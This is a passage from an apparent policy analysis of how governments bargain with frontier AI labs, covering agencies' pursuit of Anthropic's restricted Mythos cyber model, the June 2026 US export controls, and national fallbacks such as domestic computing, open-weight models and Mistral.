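For an agency, *m* depends on when it can start using each model, which may be long after release. If a lab's new versions take three months longer to approve than its rival's, a nine-month lead shrinks to six. The Pentagon can move quickly. An official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times story, said that it had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The same story reports that the government's new reviews of frontier models exempt open ones. A 30-day wait before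 release would cut a closed model's lead by a month for every customer outside the government. With *g* at 40, that month is worth about 3.

### Where a newer model stops mattering

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when cheap models catch up for good. It compares a developer that keeps raising its spending with one on a fixed budget, which benefits only from the better chips and algorithms available to both. If a measure of performance has a ceiling, such as 100% of questions answered correctly, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing because both developers' models approach the ceiling.

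Without a ceiling on performance, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which rises by just a fixed amount each time computing power is squared. Suppose a model gains one point for every tenfold increase in effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as chips. If the leader's effective computing grows tenfold a year and the cheaper developer's grows threefold, the leader is 2.6 points ahead after five years and 5.2 points ahead after ten.

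Two software engineers could therefore disagree about whether the leading model is worth paying more for. An engineer who checks the code every few hours and wants each piece to be right will see less and less difference between the leader and its rival. One who wants to hand over the longest task a model can manage will keep paying for the leader, because a small difference in reliability matters much more over a long task. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right does so about 90% of the time.

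The theory exaggerates the leader's advantage in one respect, because real open-weight labs do not stay on a fixed budget. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company presented it as the first open model in its size class, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

Sales data show the same split between tasks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can change models by editing one line of text. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period. The share halved in about nine weeks in programming and about seven months in role-play, but did not fall in translation. Translators apparently gained little from each new release, so *g* for their work was close to zero.

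Government agencies move far more slowly than these buyers, as the Pentagon's seven-month removal of Claude showed. But the data also suggest how quickly an installed copy goes out of date. A model version loses about 96% of its revenue share in a year, while the capability its developer carries into the next version loses only 40–50% of its value.

### Work in which an opponent also improves

For cyber operations, the value of a model depends partly on what other people's models can do. Suppose a network has 100 flaws, and a better model finds every flaw that a weaker one finds, plus some more. The leading model finds 60 and the substitute finds 50. While the attackers' model finds 40, an agency that repairs every flaw its own model finds is equally safe with either, so G is 0. Once the attackers' model finds 60, the agency would leave ten of those flaws open if it used the substitute and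 none if it used the leading model. If the agency loses 3 a year for each open flaw, G rises to 30, even though the two models available to it haven't changed.

Progress in this field has been fast. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that over 18 months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65.

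How much an agency gains from such a model depends partly on how fast it can fix flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI systems may already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. An agency with enough staff to repair 20 flaws a month gains nothing this month from a model that finds 60 instead of 50. Many agencies would gain more from hiring people to install updates than from a better model.

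Officials who think about China tend to value the lead itself. Some of them believe Anthropic is a big reason the United States is probably 6–12 months ahead in using AI for defence, according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026). These are impressions, not measurements, but if they are right, an agency that replaced the leading American model with one six months older could give up half or all of that lead.

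The next table sorts government work roughly by these tests.

| Work | What a newer model adds | Likely effect on G |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, travel forms, translation | Little, once the text is correct | Falls to about zero |
| Summaries that an analyst checks | Fewer missed details | Small and shrinking |
| Long tasks carried out by agents, including software | More steps without an error | Persists while the frontier moves |
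| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Flaws that an opponent cannot yet find | Can grow as opponents improve |

### Why agencies wanted Mythos despite the ban

In 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's Claude, several US agencies were trying to get or keep Mythos, the company's model with unusual hacking skills.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April to around 40 organisations, saying its offensive abilities made a wider release too dangerous. The recipients included the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cites two sources for this, one of whom said other parts of the Pentagon were also using the model. At the time, government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

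Civilian agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos too. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quotes an administration official saying that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. The official added that the Department of Energy worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid and is not interested in the dispute over weapons. Anthropic's restrictions did not interfere with the department's work, so it only had to consider how much better the model was.

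The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, got full access to Mythos Preview in early June, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. It still had no clear guidance from the White House. A month later, the agency was reportedly scanning government code with the model (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*).

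The NSA went further, first trying Mythos on its own systems, then looking for flaws in Microsoft's, and then exploring offensive uses, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, which draws on a Financial Times report. An anonymous source told the Financial Times that Anthropic had sent engineers to help, according to CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA*.

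US agencies sought and used Anthropic's restricted model while the designation was in force. Most of the details come from unnamed officials, but several news organisations reported them independently, and Emil Michael confirmed the general position in public. MeriTalk reported that he told a conference the Pentagon would not take Anthropic back as a vendor, but also called Mythos a "national security moment". In August officials described the NSA's use as "experimental". A former senior official told the New York Times that ending that use would have been "unilateral disarmament".

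The episode supports the idea that leverage depends on the task. The officials could do without Claude for summarising reports, but they could not find a model as good as Mythos. Anthropic's standing with the Pentagon did not otherwise improve, and there is no public record of what the agencies paid.

The government also showed it could itself cut off the supply. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to test them, reportedly lost Mythos altogether because they had been using it through Anthropic's early-access programme.

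The NSA could test the model for itself, and it wanted to keep using it afterwards. The July tests of Kimi K3 also suggest that the closed models' lead in writing exploits was real. Both points weigh against the sceptical view that Anthropic talked up the danger to win back customers. A second administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and added that they were working, and Woodward and Rogoyski count warnings about dangerous models among the ways labs promote themselves.

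### Models that labs keep to themselves

Anthropic gave Mythos to a few dozen organisations, but labs may decide not to release their strongest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt these can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought training should stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

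In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question thought labs would keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant predicted that labs would train a large model, withhold it because rivals could copy its answers, and sell smaller models trained from it. Twenty people are too few for a forecast, but their reasoning fits the labs' recent efforts to prevent distillation.

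Holding a model back shifts a lab's leverage from the general market to a few favoured buyers, of which a government is the most likely. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the public frontier, which is itself six months behind a lab's internal model. With *g* at 40, G is 20 for an ordinary customer but 40 for an agency with access to the internal model, and the agency's price rises from 30 to 40. If the lab then releases nothing for six months, substitutes catch up with its public model, and G falls to 0 for everyone except the agency.

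A lab might also sell the results of a model without handing the model over. Mills reports that some people see this as a solution, in which companies sell products for science, mathematics or business but keep their strongest models in-house. This would be awkward for an intelligence agency, which would have to send its problems to the lab. The lab could then see what the agency was working on, and would regain the control it gives up when it installs a copy of the model on a classified network.

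Labs cannot hold back everything for long. They need revenue to pay for computing they have already ordered, and the government has legal ways to ask for access. An internal model gives a lab no bargaining power if the customer does not believe it exists or cannot test it, though well-publicised results such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis help convince customers.

The most valuable internal use may be AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and cites OpenAI's goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such tools made a lab's research 50% faster while its rivals kept their old pace, a six-month lead would grow within a year to 12 months of ordinary progress. With *g* at 40, G would rise from 20 to 40.

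Rivals would probably keep improving, since they can use public models to speed up their own research. Research also needs chips for testing ideas, so faster thinking alone may not speed it up proportionally.

### Tools that outlast a lead

A lab whose model is no longer better than its rivals' can still earn money from the software that customers have built around it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains why two equally capable models may not be interchangeable in practice. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can change a model's score, and even which of two models scores higher. Adjustments that a customer trained for one version of a model can work less well after the maker updates it.

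For this reason, labs have been selling coding tools and agents as well as access to a model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that open-weight competition puts pressure mainly on the model itself and less on the services around it. In the last row of the first table, the lab's profit is half of S, and all of it comes from these services.

But that profit goes to whoever owns the tools, and at the Pentagon that is often not the lab. Palantir's Maven kept its users while the models inside it changed. To benefit from S, a lab has to persuade agencies to build on the lab's tools, which they have had good reason to avoid since 2026.

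### Interchangeable goods or a widening lead

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that models are becoming interchangeable, like fuel from different suppliers. It contrasts the rising cost of frontier training with the cost of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. In 2024, Amodei expected frontier training to reach $5–10 billion a run by 2025–2026, while R1 reportedly cost under $6 million to train. Figures like R1's usually leave out earlier experiments and failed runs, so the true difference is smaller, but it would still be large.

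Prices in ordinary use support the same conclusion. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* cites a developer who estimated that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 on a leading US model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. The paper finds no visible tendency for closed models to extend their lead. If this continues, a government will be able to buy models the way it buys office software, and a lab that objects to a contract term will have little bargaining power.

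The argument that the lead will widen starts with the cost of catching up. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) sets out a scenario in which a frontier training run costs $18–38 billion by 2030, while good-enough performance costs about $5 million. Few companies could afford a frontier run, and those that could would have no obvious reason to give the model away. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) notes that open-weight releases may stop, especially if the firms behind them come close to the frontier and can charge for their models. Automated research would add to the leader's advantage if it worked as the labs hope.

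These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Fogelson and colleagues expect frontier capability to spread widely in some fields and stay concentrated in others, and in the *Memory Scarcity* scenario closed models survive as a premium product for a minority of tasks. The evidence that models are interchangeable is already good for translation and office work but weak for cyber operations, where the government's handling of Mythos suggests they are not. It is uncertain whether the frontier lead there will widen. The measured lag on cyber tests was about as long in October 2026 as a year earlier, but those tests compared released models, and nobody outside the labs has measured how far ahead the unreleased ones are.

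Several observations over the next two years would help to decide between them.

| What to watch | If models become interchangeable | If the lead widens |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on unpublished tests of long, difficult tasks | Falls well below 8 months | Grows past a year |
| Extra price for the newest model | Disappears soon after each release | Lasts, even as older models get cheaper |
| Open-weight releases | Labs keep publishing their best models | The strongest labs stop publishing |
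| Government contracts | Agencies change suppliers without special terms | Agencies seek exceptions for one lab's model |

The last row is the most direct evidence about bargaining power, but it is the hardest for outsiders to observe because most of the contracts are secret. The first row is easier to observe, and a government that ran its own private tests every few months would know before anyone else which forecast was coming true.

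### Safety limits when a substitute is ready

Substitutes also affect how strict a lab can be about use. A restriction rules out a deal if it reduces the deal's value to the buyer by more than the total gain, which is G + S when L is 0. In the invented example, that limit is 50 with a nine-month lag and 30 with a three-month lag. If G is 0 and the agency has prepared a substitute, so that S is 5, the lab can get almost nothing.

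Many people in government think this is how it should be. Hegseth told Amodei that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses the missiles it makes. On this view, a company with a temporary technical lead has no mandate to make rules about war or surveillance, and competition protects the public from a supplier that tries. This argument about authority does not depend on the missile comparison, which is imperfect because a missile has one purpose and a language model can be used for anything from travel forms to mass surveillance.

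The opposing view is that competition rewards the lab that sets the fewest limits on use. Five labs might all prefer to forbid the same use, yet each will drop the ban if it expects another to do so and take the contract. A limit may also reflect what a lab has learned in testing, so a rival that omits it is not necessarily selling a more reliable model. Horowitz and Nguyen doubt that a system of accountability inside the government works unless the officials running it respect institutional checks. If those officials do not, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks left.

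Nguyen and Horowitz agree that Congress should be more involved, and Nguyen wants it to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. A statutory limit would apply to any model an agency used, including an open-weight model with no supplier to object, so better substitutes could not weaken it. Someone would still have to enforce it on classified networks.

Until there is such a law, the limits that labs set will hold mainly where the labs are far ahead of their rivals. Anthropic lost its contract over two restrictions on Claude, but officials were ready to accept an agreement that kept Mythos away from Americans' data. A lab that cares about safety limits therefore has a reason to stay ahead, which it can do only by training more powerful models, including the kind that many of its own employees are afraid to release.

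## Governments that host no frontier lab

Most governments buy frontier models from a company in another country. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China. A ministry in Paris or Delhi can refuse to buy Claude, but it cannot bar American contractors from using the model or delay Anthropic's next release in the United States. The ministry is also usually a small customer, and the US government can end its access even when the ministry and the lab are both content with their contract.

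In the earlier invented example, a lab whose costs are 10 charges 35, or 20 if the buyer can credibly threaten it with losses of 30 elsewhere. A foreign ministry that can't make such a threat pays 35. If the sale also needs Washington's permission, the US government may want part of the gain of 50 from the sale. An equal three-way split would leave the lab and the ministry with about 17 each instead of 25. Washington can take its share as policy concessions instead of money. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an agreement on a huge American-equipped data centre campus.

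### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls after another company said it had found a way round Mythos's safeguards, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users, so it disabled both models for everyone. Customers who used the models through a cloud company lost access at the same time.

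The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers found that tools built on Fable 5 had stopped working. The damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on public sale for only a few days and Anthropic's older models still worked. A withdrawal after two years of use would be far more disruptive.

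Losing Mythos mattered more for security agencies. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies that lost access. ENISA had probably been promised access but not yet received it, since one of its officials had said earlier that month that it had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. India was in a similar position, as the order came days after reports that it was among a select group of countries with access to Mythos, according to The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend*.

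Allied governments took their complaints to Washington because Anthropic could not lawfully help them. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to the president told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. The European Commission also held talks with the White House. At the G7 summit in France, President Macron looked for a way to supply the models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

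Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but sources disagree on whether the US also lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department removed the restrictions on both models, while Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) says it kept those on Mythos 5. Either way, India still could not use Mythos 5 in early July, because only the original members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted users, had access.

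Politicians responded mainly by calling for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data under national control. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) reports that former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country's AI capability was now the central question for national defence. India's government asked its policy think tank, Niti Aayog, to find gaps in the country's AI strategy, according to Kumar in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

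Most of the money officials pointed to was already planned. The European Commission had published its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, with a target of €422 billion of investment over a decade but no confirmed funding. Britain had launched its £500 million fund for domestic AI firms in April. The withdrawal strengthened the case for these programmes, but there is little evidence yet that it made them bigger.

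### What a fallback costs

How much a government should spend on a fallback depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much of the loss the fallback would prevent. Suppose an agency estimates a one-in-ten chance of losing its model each year, and would lose 60 without a fallback but 20 with one. The fallback is then worth up to 4 a year. The table compares five kinds of fallback, using Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for the cost of domestic machines.

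| Fallback | Case | Cost | Capability | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access | ENISA and Mythos 5 | The lab's price, plus any political conditions | At or near the frontier | The lab and Washington |
| Domestic machines | Britain's Isambard-AI | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | That of the model they run | Imported chips |
| Open-weight models | Indian firms considering GLM-5.2 and Qwen | No fee to the lab in most cases, but machines and staff | Months behind | Mostly Chinese labs, for new versions |
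| Regional supplier | Mistral and the French armed forces | Not public | Behind the leading American labs | American chips and a single supplier |
| Pooled purchasing | The EU's planned "gigafactories" | A share of a €200 billion target | Depends on what members run | Imported chips and agreement among members |

Negotiating access gets a government the best model but the least secure supply. At a summit in Washington, India's technology secretary, S. Krishnan, told the Americans that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs", according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reports that he came away with an understanding that the United States would not cut off technology once it had provided it. This is an Indian official's account of a conversation, and no published text binds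 the United States. Even if Washington keeps its word, the assurance does not cover models that India has never received, such as Mythos 5.

The price of access is small by comparison. Glasswing members pay $25 per million tokens Mythos reads and $125 per million it writes, according to The Next Web. At those rates, an agency would pay about $312 for the model to read 10 million tokens of code and write 500,000 tokens of findings. Other terms are harder to agree on. ENISA's talks also covered how far Anthropic's access to EU systems would extend, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

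Running models on domestic machines protects a government from a sudden cut-off, as installed copies of Claude protected the Pentagon. Britain's main public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips and draws roughly 5 megawatts. It is far too small to serve the whole country but ample for sensitive government work. The British government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, though it will still have to buy most of the chips from American companies. A chip embargo would take effect slowly because installed machines would keep running, whereas a foreign provider can cut off access to a model on its own servers within hours.

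Those machines need a model, and an open-weight one is the easiest to obtain. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run its largest model, Kimi K3. Assuming each chip costs $50,000, including servers and networking, the total is about $3.2 million. Almost any government could afford that, though a busy service would need several such sets of chips. Gupta reports that Indian companies are considering the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Qwen, and that those that switch may not return to Claude even if access is secure, because they would have to test and certify their systems again.

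India's technology ministry did not wait for Mythos either. Krishnan said it was testing critical code with other models that were "60-70% as capable", but he did not explain the measure. If he meant that they find about 65% of the flaws that Mythos finds, an attacker with a model as good as Mythos could still exploit the other 35%.

Open-weight models also carry political risk. Reports in July suggested that Washington might restrict the use of Chinese models, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the parameters and own enough machines to run them, because a government can lose access to a hosted open-weight model as easily as to a closed one.

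### Mistral and the French armed forces

France has the strongest regional alternative in Europe. Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, agreed in February 2025 to develop defence models with Helsing, a German maker of military drones and software. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced, without giving a price, a framework agreement that opens Mistral's models to all its services and several public research bodies. The models will run on infrastructure that France controls.

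The agreement puts France in the position of a host government. France can regulate, invest in and protect Mistral, and no foreign official can order the company to withdraw a model from French troops. But Mistral buys its chips from Nvidia, and American venture funds are among its shareholders. It is also much smaller than its American rivals. In June 2026 it was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion from investors, about a twentieth of what Anthropic had raised the month before.

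Nolan says Mistral's models lag American ones. If they are a year behind, France gives up 40 by using them for the fast-moving work in the earlier example, but almost nothing by using them for translation. The French army could reasonably use Mistral for most of its staff work and still want an American model for finding software flaws.

A national supplier also creates a new dependence. If France will buy only from a French lab, Mistral has no domestic competitor and can charge more or insist on its own usage terms. The EU's AI Act would not settle such a dispute, because it excludes systems used exclusively for defence. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, points out that a European lab refusing a military use could rely only on its contract. For Germany or Poland, Mistral is another foreign company, and the French government could one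 day restrict its exports.

### Buying together, and NATO's Maven

Small countries can pool their orders, much as the General Services Administration buys for many American agencies. The EU hopes to support four or five gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to share computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Such a group can bargain for better prices and afford machines that none of its members would buy alone. Its members also have to agree on whose requests get priority when the machines are full, and their demand may peak at the same time.

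NATO has gone furthest in buying military AI jointly. In March 2025 its communications agency bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations. NATO said the purchase took only six months from the first statement of requirements, but did not publish the price. Members get a common picture of a battlefield without each having to build its own system.

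In exchange, 32 countries now depend on one American integrator, Palantir. A member that stopped trusting the company could not easily leave on its own, because it would lose the operational picture its allies use. Replacing the system for every member would be even harder, given how deeply the Pentagon found Maven embedded in its own work.

Still, shared use gives the allies some protection. By long custom an American general leads Allied Command Operations, and American forces would fight alongside the others. Cutting NATO off from Maven would hurt Washington's own commander, so a threat to do so is much less credible than a threat to cut off a British hospital. Shared use did not protect NATO's access to Mythos in June, perhaps because no operation depended on Mythos. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington was still deciding in July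 which allies could use it.

### Is running a model enough?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries with little AI industry can realistically control how they run models but cannot train models at the frontier. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a government that paid for one frontier model would soon face a much larger bill for the next. It would also need researchers it does not have. They recommend spending on computers to run models, staff to test those models and work to adapt them to national languages, while negotiating for access to the best American models.

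The training half of the argument is convincing for frontier models, but for models a year or so behind, chips are less of an obstacle than the huge budgets suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski allow for this when they write that a determined state can always build last year's model. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Isambard-AI could repeat the training run in about a month if its chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. A gigafactory would have almost twenty times as many chips. Britain mainly lacks Moonshot's experienced staff and the results of its earlier experiments. Moonshot may also have trained on stronger models' answers, which a British public project could not easily do.

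A government that runs AI models on its own machines may still depend on foreign suppliers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. Building a national data centre therefore often replaces dependence on an American model with dependence on American chips and engineers. A country that controls its machines today could also find it hard to add more if the United States restricts exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on most countries' imports of computing power, though the Trump administration rescinded the rule before its main obligations took effect.

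There is also no public record of a government moving important work to a domestic fallback during the June withdrawal. Regular drills, in which an agency switches off its American model for a day, would give better evidence than any index. On balance, Woodward and Rogoyski's advice is sound for most countries because it gives them time and keeps basic services running. Countries that follow it would still lack the best tools against an attacker with a frontier model, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge when they call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity".

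### What these governments can offer

Labs need electricity and land, and some countries have plenty of both. The Emirates' planned campus would draw 5 gigawatts, a thousand times as much as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, and Kenya is offering geothermal power. Western Europe has less to offer because its industrial electricity costs about twice as much as America's. A host country gains leverage once a data centre is built, although the US government can still control which chips go into it.

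The Netherlands has the strongest single asset in ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which every frontier lab depends on. But this asset is hard to use in a dispute over a model. Stopping sales would cost ASML billions and would hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea before it hurt any American lab. ASML also relies on American parts, so Washington could retaliate quickly. The Dutch government might do better to bring up ASML quietly when it negotiates access than to threaten an embargo.

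Governments can bargain with data that nobody else has. Ukraine holds years of drone footage from the front, which a lab could not collect in peacetime, and India has speech and text in languages the labs serve poorly. A government that hands over a copy has little left to bargain with, so it does better to let a lab train on the data inside a facility the government controls.

Britain's main asset is its skill in testing, which labs and Washington evidently find useful, but not useful enough to guarantee it access to new models. Its AI Security Institute examined the Mythos preview in April, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, says it has more capacity than its American counterpart. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that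 month, the White House wanted to review new American models before Britain tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

Control over access to a large market gives more durable leverage, at least to the EU. Before its AI Act became enforceable against the most capable models on 2 August, the Commission said it would use its new powers to obtain Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. It received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5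 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission has not said whether the threat secured access. Anthropic had agreed in principle before the powers took effect, but the US order in June had interrupted the talks, so the timing is weak evidence either way.

Foreign buyers also benefit from America's wish to sell. Washington wants allies to build on American chips, cloud services and models rather than Chinese ones, and Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that Washington cannot export the full set while withholding the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others GPS in a crisis, and Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Each cut-off makes a similar investment in AI easier to justify. But a navigation satellite works for more than a decade,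 while a model built to replace Mythos would need a successor within months.
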